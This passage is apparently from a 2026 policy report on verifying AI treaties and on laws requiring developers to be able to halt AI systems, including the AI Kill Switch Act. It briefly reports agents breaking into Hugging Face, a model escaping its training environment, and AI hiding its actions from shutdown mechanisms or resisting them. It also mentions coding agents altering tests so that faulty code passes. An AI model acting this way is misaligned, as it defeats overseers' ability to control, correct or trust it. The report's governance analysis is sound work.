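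Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is right, even the earliest treaty or new hardware may come too late, and the first protection against such a swarm will have to come from measures that need neither.

### Capacity first

People who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare for it, and MIRI's case for an Off Switch relies on this. Barnett and Scher compared four possible futures: an Off Switch followed by a worldwide halt, a US government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation of private companies, and a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They prefer the halt. But a government in any of the other three futures would probably want to know where the chips are and how to shut them down, so the preparation has some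 value even if MIRI's wider view is wrong.

MIRI has also drafted a treaty that such tools would support. The draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale training and dangerous AI research. People could still use current, safe applications. The agreement would take effect in phases. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require oversight of runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

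These limits are low, since even the upper one is a hundredth of the 10^26-operation reporting threshold in the since-revoked 2023 US executive order. A hundred H100s training a model would take about 290 days to perform 10^24 operations and less than three days to perform 10^22. Inspectors would therefore have to find groups of a hundred chips or fewer, which is much harder than watching the few data centres that can train a frontier model today. Restrictions on research would be even harder to verify, because a small team can improve an algorithm without using many chips.

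Building verification capacity first does not give governments a reason to sign a treaty. American and Russian engineers finished a method for inspecting surplus plutonium, but neither government ever used it. Opponents of a limit can also delay it by repeatedly asking for better equipment. Engineers also cannot fully test their devices against a rival who has not agreed to take part. They can hire people to attack the equipment, which would expose many flaws, but the rival would still have to trust their account of the results.

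### Treaty first

A signed treaty can give engineers the budget, deadline and right of entry they often lack. It also defines what they have to measure. Governments built most of the test-ban monitoring stations after the 1996 treaty had specified their number and type.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* includes a proposal that leans towards this order. The United Nations General Assembly would open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting testing standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a treaty would probably be fairer to countries without frontier developers, but talks among so many governments could easily take longer.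 If the talks took three years, and building verification capability after signature took another three, the treaty would be verifiable only after six years.

The danger is the period between signature and verification, which lasts three years in the example. During that time each government would have to rely on satellites and spies, which reveal little about the work inside a data centre. A country that complied would restrain its own AI work without knowing whether its rival was doing the same. The period could also last indefinitely, as it has for the Biological Weapons Convention.

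### Both at once

Building capacity while negotiating a treaty lets engineers and diplomats correct each other. Diplomats learn early when a rule they favor can't be verified, and engineers learn which secrets each government refuses to expose. Seismologists worked this way when they ran data exchanges during the test-ban talks.

The drawback is that one quarrel can stop both jobs. A government angry about tariffs can cancel the next meeting of engineers and lose almost nothing. Preliminary results may also discourage the negotiators, as the American seismic data of 1958 did. Universities and laboratories in other countries could do part of the work, so that it would depend less on how each summit goes.

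### Domestic rules first

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has changed its mind about whether domestic regulation or international coordination should come first. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. A few weeks later, in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who write for the group, said it might be good to start with domestic rules and then expand them into an international agreement, the earlier the better. They called their proposals tentative because they had spent less than a week on them.

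Their argument is partly practical, since a government needs no foreign permission to regulate its own companies. They also think that slowing American developers would slow China. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to distill or steal.

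How long an American pause could last without China catching up depends on how much China's progress would slow without new American models to learn from. As an illustration, if China were six months behind, it would catch up in six months at its usual speed and in 12 months at half that speed. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an explainer by josefely (2026), takes the more common view that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. The two positions are closer than they look, because Lifland and colleagues also regard domestic pacing as a step towards an international agreement.

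#### The rules that companies might face

Lifland and colleagues suggest a temporary pause, followed by rules that let training resume. One option would reserve 70% of a company's computing power for outside users and another 25% for safety work. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. If both percentages refer to the same total, at most 5% would remain for private training and research. Publication would help avoid arguments about what counts as safety work, because a company gains much less from disguising a capability improvement as safety work if its rivals can read about it.

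An alternative rule would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage the research or pass their own aims on to the next model. Auditors would need to see which model did which work, and companies would no doubt dispute what counted as AI research.

Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would be a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government might require less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company at this ceiling for a year would create a risk of about 11%, so a lasting rule would need a much lower limit. These estimates are also subjective, which the researchers admit makes the rule less robust to a malicious or incompetent government.

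#### Amodei's three steps

Amodei would start with the companies themselves. His plan of September 2026 has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the rest.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it would need government support.
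3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with proper attention to verification.

The steps need not come strictly in this order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or autonomous attacks from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Whether capacity, domestic law or a treaty comes first, a sensible test is whether anyone would use the time gained by a pause, since it has no value otherwise.

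The Toda Peace Institute accepts his account of the danger but objects that governance can't be limited to a coalition of democracies. This objection is strongest if the global step comes after a long delay. Embedded evaluators at American companies would reassure China only if it could see and trust their reports, and American developers would find it hard to keep slowing down if China did nothing.

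### Commitments with conditions

A country or company can avoid slowing down alone by promising to slow down only if others do. Anthropic made such an offer in *When AI builds itself*, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* dates to 4 June 2026. The offer requires very little of the company until verification exists, but it means verification could change the company's behaviour.

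Such conditions become harder to meet as the number of required members grows. If each country had an independent 90% chance of ratifying, a treaty that needed two of them would have an 81% chance of taking effect, and one that needed 44, like the 1996 test ban, about a 1% chance. Real governments influence each other, so the true odds would differ, but every required member could still block the treaty. An AI agreement could begin with the few countries that can train frontier models and add others later.

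A commitment can instead take effect only after a warning sign. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce. She argues that each side needs only enough confidence that the other is also constrained, not trust. Governments may find it easier to accept a limit that applies only after something has gone wrong. josefely's scenario for a US-Chinese slowdown also begins after a warning shot.

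A trigger is more a way to use early capacity than an alternative to building it. The parties would have to build the equipment before the warning sign appeared. If a warning came tomorrow and verification still took three years to build, the halt would either start three years too late or rely on trust alone. The parties must also agree on the sign in advance, and no measure of AI danger is widely trusted yet.

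### When it pays to comply

Verification does not have to catch every violation. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Let G be what a party gains from cheating if nobody detects it, L what it loses if somebody does, and p the chance of detection. If complying counts as zero, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL

This is negative, so that complying is the better choice, when

p > G/(G + L)

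A chance of detection above 50% is enough if the gain and the loss are equal, and above 10% is enough if the loss is nine times the gain. AI may be a difficult case because the gain could be enormous. If a secret lead were worth 19 times the penalty, cheating would break even at a 95% chance of detection, the figure in the earlier sampling example.

Detection also has to lead to a penalty. Suppose a cheater would gain as much from an unpunished violation as it would lose from a punished one. If other governments punish only 60% of the violations they detect, rather than all of them, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50% to about 83%. If they punish only half, even a cheater certain to be detected would expect to do no worse than if it had complied.

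False accusations weaken the incentive too, because an honest party then risks the penalty as well. If it faces a chance a of wrongful punishment, the condition becomes

p > (G + aL)/(G + L)

In the sampling example, honest mistakes produced at least one mismatch 26% of the time. If every mismatch led to a penalty, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 50% to 63%, assuming the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught. So asking questions and taking more samples before imposing a penalty also helps deterrence.

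The order of events affects every term in the condition. Building verification early raises p, the chance of detecting a violation, from the day the treaty takes effect, whereas p may be very low for years under a treaty-first plan. Finding a violation quickly reduces G, the gain from cheating, because the cheater has less time to benefit. L, the cheater's loss if caught, depends mostly on politics. It includes the loss of the treaty itself, because rivals may stop complying too. A treaty that both sides value is therefore easier to enforce.

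A potential cheater acts on its own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may differ from the real chance. Joint tests could help deter cheating, because a government that has watched the equipment find a hidden training run will be less tempted to try one. They could also encourage cheating if the equipment failed during the test.

### Secrets that inspection exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement may also reveal information that a rival could use to attack the inspected country or gain an advantage over it. Two countries that both want a limit may still fail to agree, because any inspection that would satisfy one of them would expose the other too much.

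An agreement must therefore pass two tests. Inspection must make p high enough to deter cheating, and its cost in lost secrets must be lower than the value of the agreement. Suppose a government values an agreement at 5 units and needs a 50% chance of detecting violations. Satellites might offer 20% at a cost of 1, and inspectors free to read everything might offer 90% at a cost of 10. Neither would do. A device that reported only whether declared work matched the records might offer 80% at a cost of 3, and an agreement would become possible. (These numbers are also invented.)

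Early engineering can produce a device that verifies computing without exposing secrets, at least for declared computing. Those secrets are mostly code, data and weights, and the proposed schemes let a verifier compare results without reading any of them. The design and mutual testing take years, which is a good reason to start before a treaty.

Engineering helps less with other secrets. A complete chip registry would give a rival a list of sites to bomb or sabotage, even if the code were well protected. Location checks accurate only to a few hundred kilometres would reduce this danger, but inspectors would still need addresses to count chips. Searching for undeclared data centres is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because inspectors would need to enter buildings that might contain military work unrelated to AI.

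Better devices could therefore make some currently impossible agreements possible, probably starting with those about large, declared data centres. They would do little for a ban that depended on finding a hundred chips in a secret building.

### Falling behind, and giving up control

Many American officials and companies fear that a pause would make the United States lose its lead. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

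Anthropic supports pacing but shares part of this concern. In an essay comparing two scenarios for 2028, it argued that democracies must lead in developing and using AI, and that America and its allies should mainly avoid squandering their large advantage in computing. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China with throttling to encourage a mutual deal. A credible threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese leaders to depend even less on American technology, which would weaken later threats.

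This disagreement affects what verification has to measure. If both countries slow down at the same rate, the gap between them stays about the same, and verifiers must keep measuring progress in each. If both accept the same ceiling on capability, China can catch up to the United States at that ceiling. That seems more likely to attract China, but the United States would have to wait while China caught up. American negotiators would need to believe that the ceiling was worth the danger of losing their lead.

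Other critics fear that controls introduced for an emergency would become permanent. Chip registries and licences would give whoever ran them considerable power over the economy, and voters in any one country would find it hard to remove an international body able to restrict AI systems. A government could also use the licensing system against political opponents while calling it a safety measure.

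If a government builds a cut-off mechanism before the legislature has decided who may use it, officials will have the power before there are rules for using it. It would be safer to pass the law on halts before connecting the equipment. Expiry dates also help, although a treaty that lapses easily gives rivals less assurance. One compromise is to let each halt expire quickly but keep the duty to accept inspections for longer.

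### Joint work by Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not yet about verifying limits on it. In September they held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss pacing frontier AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was less optimistic but did not rule out progress.

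The US-China summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). It did produce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

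In a speech on 10 November about the plans for that month's exchange, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

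The incident channel could help in an emergency, because a government that learns of an escaped model within hours can protect its own networks. But it is not verification, since each side decides what to report. An embarrassed government could stay silent, and companies may be slow to tell their governments what happened. The channel would be more valuable if the two countries agreed in advance which incidents they had to report. The list could also become a first draft of the warning signs Wagman wants.

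Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent described the main AI result as an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and said AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

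This is a worthwhile principle, but almost nobody could check whether it is being followed. An observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or software approved it. Harack and colleagues put rules for AI weapons among the hardest to verify, so the two presidents' first promise gives verification engineers very little to work on. The agreement may still help if each military issues orders to implement it and explains them to the other.

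Trade disputes make joint engineering harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne also quotes Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China continued to shift away from American chips, a registry based on American chip sales would cover less of its computing each year, and the United States would have less to offer in return for inspections.

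Researchers have gone further than their governments. Scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere published the Safe AI Forum's paper on verification five days after the Shenzhen meeting. In it, Shih and colleagues begin by turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. For example, records could confirm or contradict the claim that "this data centre trained no model above the agreed limit in March", but "the model is safe" is too vague to check. They then discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Embedded evaluators, cryptographic proofs and monitored data centres seem to be natural examples.

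Shih and colleagues also consider how rivals could do verification research that both trust, which may be the most useful part of their work for deciding what comes first. If American engineers designed a device alone, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect it. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official who had read them would hardly accept the company's assurance that a monitoring chip contained nothing hidden. Engineers from both countries who had chosen the parts and tried to break the device together would have better grounds for confidence.

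A first project could use a small cluster in a third country to train a model whose code and weights are already public. One team could try to hide an extra training run while the other looked for it, and then they could swap roles. The exercise would expose few secrets and give both governments a measured chance of detection to put into the compliance condition. The paper describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research and for work with the relevant authorities and companies.

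The next chance for the two presidents to approve such work is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They are expected to meet there for the fourth time in 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their trade truce expires on 10 January, so tariffs may well take up most of the meeting.

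## Whether developers can be required to keep a halt capability ready

A government does not have to wait for a summit or a rival's consent before requiring its own companies to be able to stop. No American law imposes this requirement yet. The main attempt to create one is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026.

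Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the company had not yet released one of the models involved.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

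Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the system from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the government considers risky
- shut the system down

The sponsors' summary, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also lists throttling, which means slowing a system or giving it less compute. The bill itself only requires CISA to consider mandating throttling, along with disabling single capabilities and moving customers to a backup or an older model.

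The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of the four steps, in proportion to the danger. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
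- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The government then checks compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

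Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the larger fine might not deter a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, because it would lose more each day by switching the model off than by paying the fine. But the Attorney General could also sue, and few companies would openly defy a court.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before new members take their seats in January. If that fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but they will be in a better position because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu chair of their caucus. His office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed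 shutdown capability. The poll is probably better evidence that the idea sounds sensible to voters than that they would tolerate a long outage.

### What the bill would miss

The bill is poorly suited to the events of 2026. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes testing. One could argue that the exemption ended when the agent left the test environment, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it still applied. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the poor fit.

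A larger omission is that the bill never mentions training runs, so a company could comply fully and still be unable to stop one. The model that escaped from OpenAI's training environment in September would probably have been outside the bill's scope too.

Lieu's office also presents the bill as a better tool than the export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. But the June order concerned a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which is not clearly a covered incident, and under the bill the Secretary may act only after an incident has occurred. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, described a broader power than the bill contains, one to act when a system "poses a credible risk".

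The loss-of-control clause also makes the trigger too wide. A coding agent that alters a test so that its faulty program passes is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Read literally, the clause could give the Secretary grounds for an order against almost any widely used agent.

Read literally, the revenue test could take effect too late for new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so until January 2028 its developer would have no duty to be able to stop it. The developer might have replaced the model by then. The test would work better if it counted revenue from all of a developer's models together.

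The cost threshold may also be too high. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough for about 7 × 10^25 operations. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models used far fewer than 10^26, so some frontier models might not be covered. The bill doesn't say whether the cost of "developing" a model includes all the experiments before the final run, and much depends on this. If chip rental became cheaper, larger runs would also fall below the $100 million threshold. CISA could fix the revenue and cost tests, since it would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but only Congress could change the definition of an incident.

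### What other laws require

California nearly imposed a broader duty in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. It required developers, before training began, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under their control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' work. The bill also required developers to write down the conditions for a shutdown, consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

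Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Developers are increasingly able to build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which has strengthened his objection to the threshold, though the objection is hardly an argument against shutdown itself.

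California's next law, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A developer that doesn't follow its own plan risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. California could enforce a commitment to a tested halt capability if a company put one in its plan, but a cautious company can reduce its exposure to fines by committing to less.

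New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish a plan and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor checking whether a company follows its plan has no reason to test a halt capability that the plan omits.

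The European Union has the strongest power to stop a model that is already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). A provider would need some way to comply with a restriction, but it does not have to prove in advance that it has one. The power also has little effect on training, because the AI Act exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market.

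The AI Act is stricter about applications it classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This is a duty to keep a halt capability ready, but it applies to the hiring software and not to the frontier model that may run underneath it.

| Law | Status | What it requires |
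|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A standing ability to halt training and use |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only a published plan |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Only a published plan |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Only a published plan, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Neither, though the Commission can restrict sales |
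| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | A standing ability to halt use, but not training |

A competing federal bill might limit what states can add. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require risk-management frameworks and assessments, depending on a developer's size. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That ban would cover the audits and reports that make a halt duty enforceable, though not the halt duty itself. Trahan's revised outline, published in November, would keep state laws that offer more protection.

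*The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have a political opening, and even a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. California would be the obvious place to try again, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there.

### What companies have promised

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. None of these is a halt capability, although an auditor who found that a company could not stop a model would presumably report it.

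The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories accepted that their measures might eventually become law.

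The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is more international, but its commitments are no firmer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

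Anthropic's chief executive has proposed going further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.
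5. The law must govern the pace of frontier development.

The speed limit in Amodei's plan comes closest to a halt capability. Anthropic has already adopted a version of it, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. The company has to be able to withhold a working model from its own researchers during the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the speed limit the most novel idea in Amodei's essay.

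Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. But in a September poll, half of American adults thought development should pause, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced legislation to temporarily pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

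Someone can share Amodei's view of a pause and still support requiring developers to be ready for one. Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, also thinks AI should keep advancing. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That commitment is more credible if the company has practised stopping.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason for legislators to decide how long the waiting period should be, though it doesn't make his principles wrong.

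### Who holds the switch

If developers must keep a halt capability ready, someone must have the power to use it, and this worries critics most. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who decides, what the switch shuts off, and when using it is justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who decides, but unclear on other points. It lists "shut down" separately from stopping the system and ending access, without defining the difference. The company must preserve the weights, so "shut down" cannot mean erasing the model. It could mean halting internal use, or just the other steps combined. Congress could define the term and narrow the loss-of-control clause to behaviour that threatens serious harm.

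Political abuse is harder to prevent by drafting. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the June order against Anthropic as "a standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. The order came while the company was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. An official with a permanent halt power could threaten to use it against a company that had offended the president, and might never need to issue an order.

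Supporters can reply that the government stopped the models in June even without such a law, under an order that came with no list of triggers, no appeal designed for the purpose and no duty to explain itself to Congress. The bill would provide all three. This is a strong argument for having some law, but the bill's safeguards are thin. The Secretary must consult two other presidential appointees but does not need their agreement. The company's first appeal goes back to the same Secretary. The report to Congress has no deadline, and an order under the bill has no expiry date.

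Amodei argued in June that government should have the power to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. Under that arrangement, an assessor would judge the danger and an official would order the stop. In a fast emergency the official might have to act first, but an assessor could review the order within days.

### Due process and property

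American companies could also challenge a halt order under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process or taking private property for public use without just compensation.

Due process usually requires a hearing before the government acts, but courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials close a dangerous surface mine immediately. The owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards, and the law defined the danger precisely enough to restrain officials. The law gave the government five days to answer a request for relief, the same deadline as in the AI Kill Switch Act.

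The AI bill is more vulnerable than the mining law in two ways. Under the mining law, a closure order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing, but the AI bill has no such limit. Lost control, as the AI bill defines it, is also much vaguer than the danger of a collapsing mine. Setting an expiry date for orders and tightening the definition would make the law easier to defend in court and harder to abuse.

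A claim for compensation would depend on how long the halt lasted and how much value it destroyed. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A court would probably also uphold a halt of a few weeks. A developer would have a better claim if the government permanently banned a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, though the danger the model posed would weaken that claim. *Tahoe-Sierra* concerned land, so it is an imperfect guide to software, and no court appears to have decided a case like this.

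These claims concern using the switch. A duty merely to keep one is much easier to defend, because governments have long required safety equipment on trains, lifts and factory machines.

### Customers, small companies and companies abroad

A halt may first hurt people who have no connection to the danger. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, written by a law firm for British businesses, criticizes the June order for cutting off the UK without warning. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

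A mechanism that can stop a widely used model can also stop it by mistake. But users lost access in June without any kill-switch law, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted work in emergencies. Without a halt duty, customers would still face halts, and those halts would be unrehearsed. The better response is to require fallback plans, much as regulators require banks to plan for their own failure. The AI Kill Switch Act is weak here because it only requires CISA to consider backups and the danger to critical infrastructure.

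The bill's $500 million revenue test reduces the burden on small companies, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and no sales. Revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a company's model can do, though it is a reasonable measure of how much paperwork the company can afford. Legislators could require a basic halt capability from every developer above a compute or capability threshold, and expensive audits only from the largest.

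A company might also move abroad to escape a duty to keep a halt capability ready. The bill's definition of a covered company isn't limited to American ones, and the bill permits investigations overseas where other laws allow them, but American inspectors would have no right to enter a foreign data centre. Moving would be hard for an existing frontier developer, which needs chips that the United States controls and customers who mostly want reliable service. A copy of the weights would be easier to move than the whole company, so the duty should cover every copy the company controls, wherever it is.

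Foreign competitors are the more serious concern. If American models could become unavailable overnight and Chinese ones could not, some buyers would choose the Chinese ones, as senators warned after the June suspension. Keeping a halt capability costs little, so buyers would lose trust mainly because they feared arbitrary orders. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that good halt mechanisms would help American companies sell AI for more demanding uses. He may be right about buyers who fear accidents, but those worried about the U.S. government will want limits on who can order a halt.

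### What an enforceable duty would contain

A regulator can enforce a duty only if it can tell when a company has broken it. A duty to "maintain a technical capability" is too vague for that. The right-hand column below gives one possible, more specific version, with illustrative figures.

| Element | AI Kill Switch Act | A more enforceable version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems offered to customers | Training, internal use and public service |
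| Maximum halt latency | None | 15 minutes for agents that can use tools, one hour for everything else |
| Drills | None | A partial test every month, an unannounced full stop every year |
| Outside audit | Only after an emergency order | Before any emergency, including during drills |
| Authority | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consultation | The Secretary for 72 hours, then a court or independent panel |
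| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours, or the appeals court within 60 days | A hearing before a judge within a week |
| Restart | No rule | Conditions stated in the order, with staged reopening |

The lack of a time limit is probably the easiest flaw to fix. Under the bill a company must preserve its weights, warn users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", but it has no deadline for the stop itself. In June at least one customer could still use Fable 5 more than four hours after the government's order, which would clearly violate a one-hour limit. The limit should run from when the company receives the order until the last copy it controls stops responding. It also has to leave time to save a checkpoint when that is safe, or companies will lose work in every drill and come to resent the drills.

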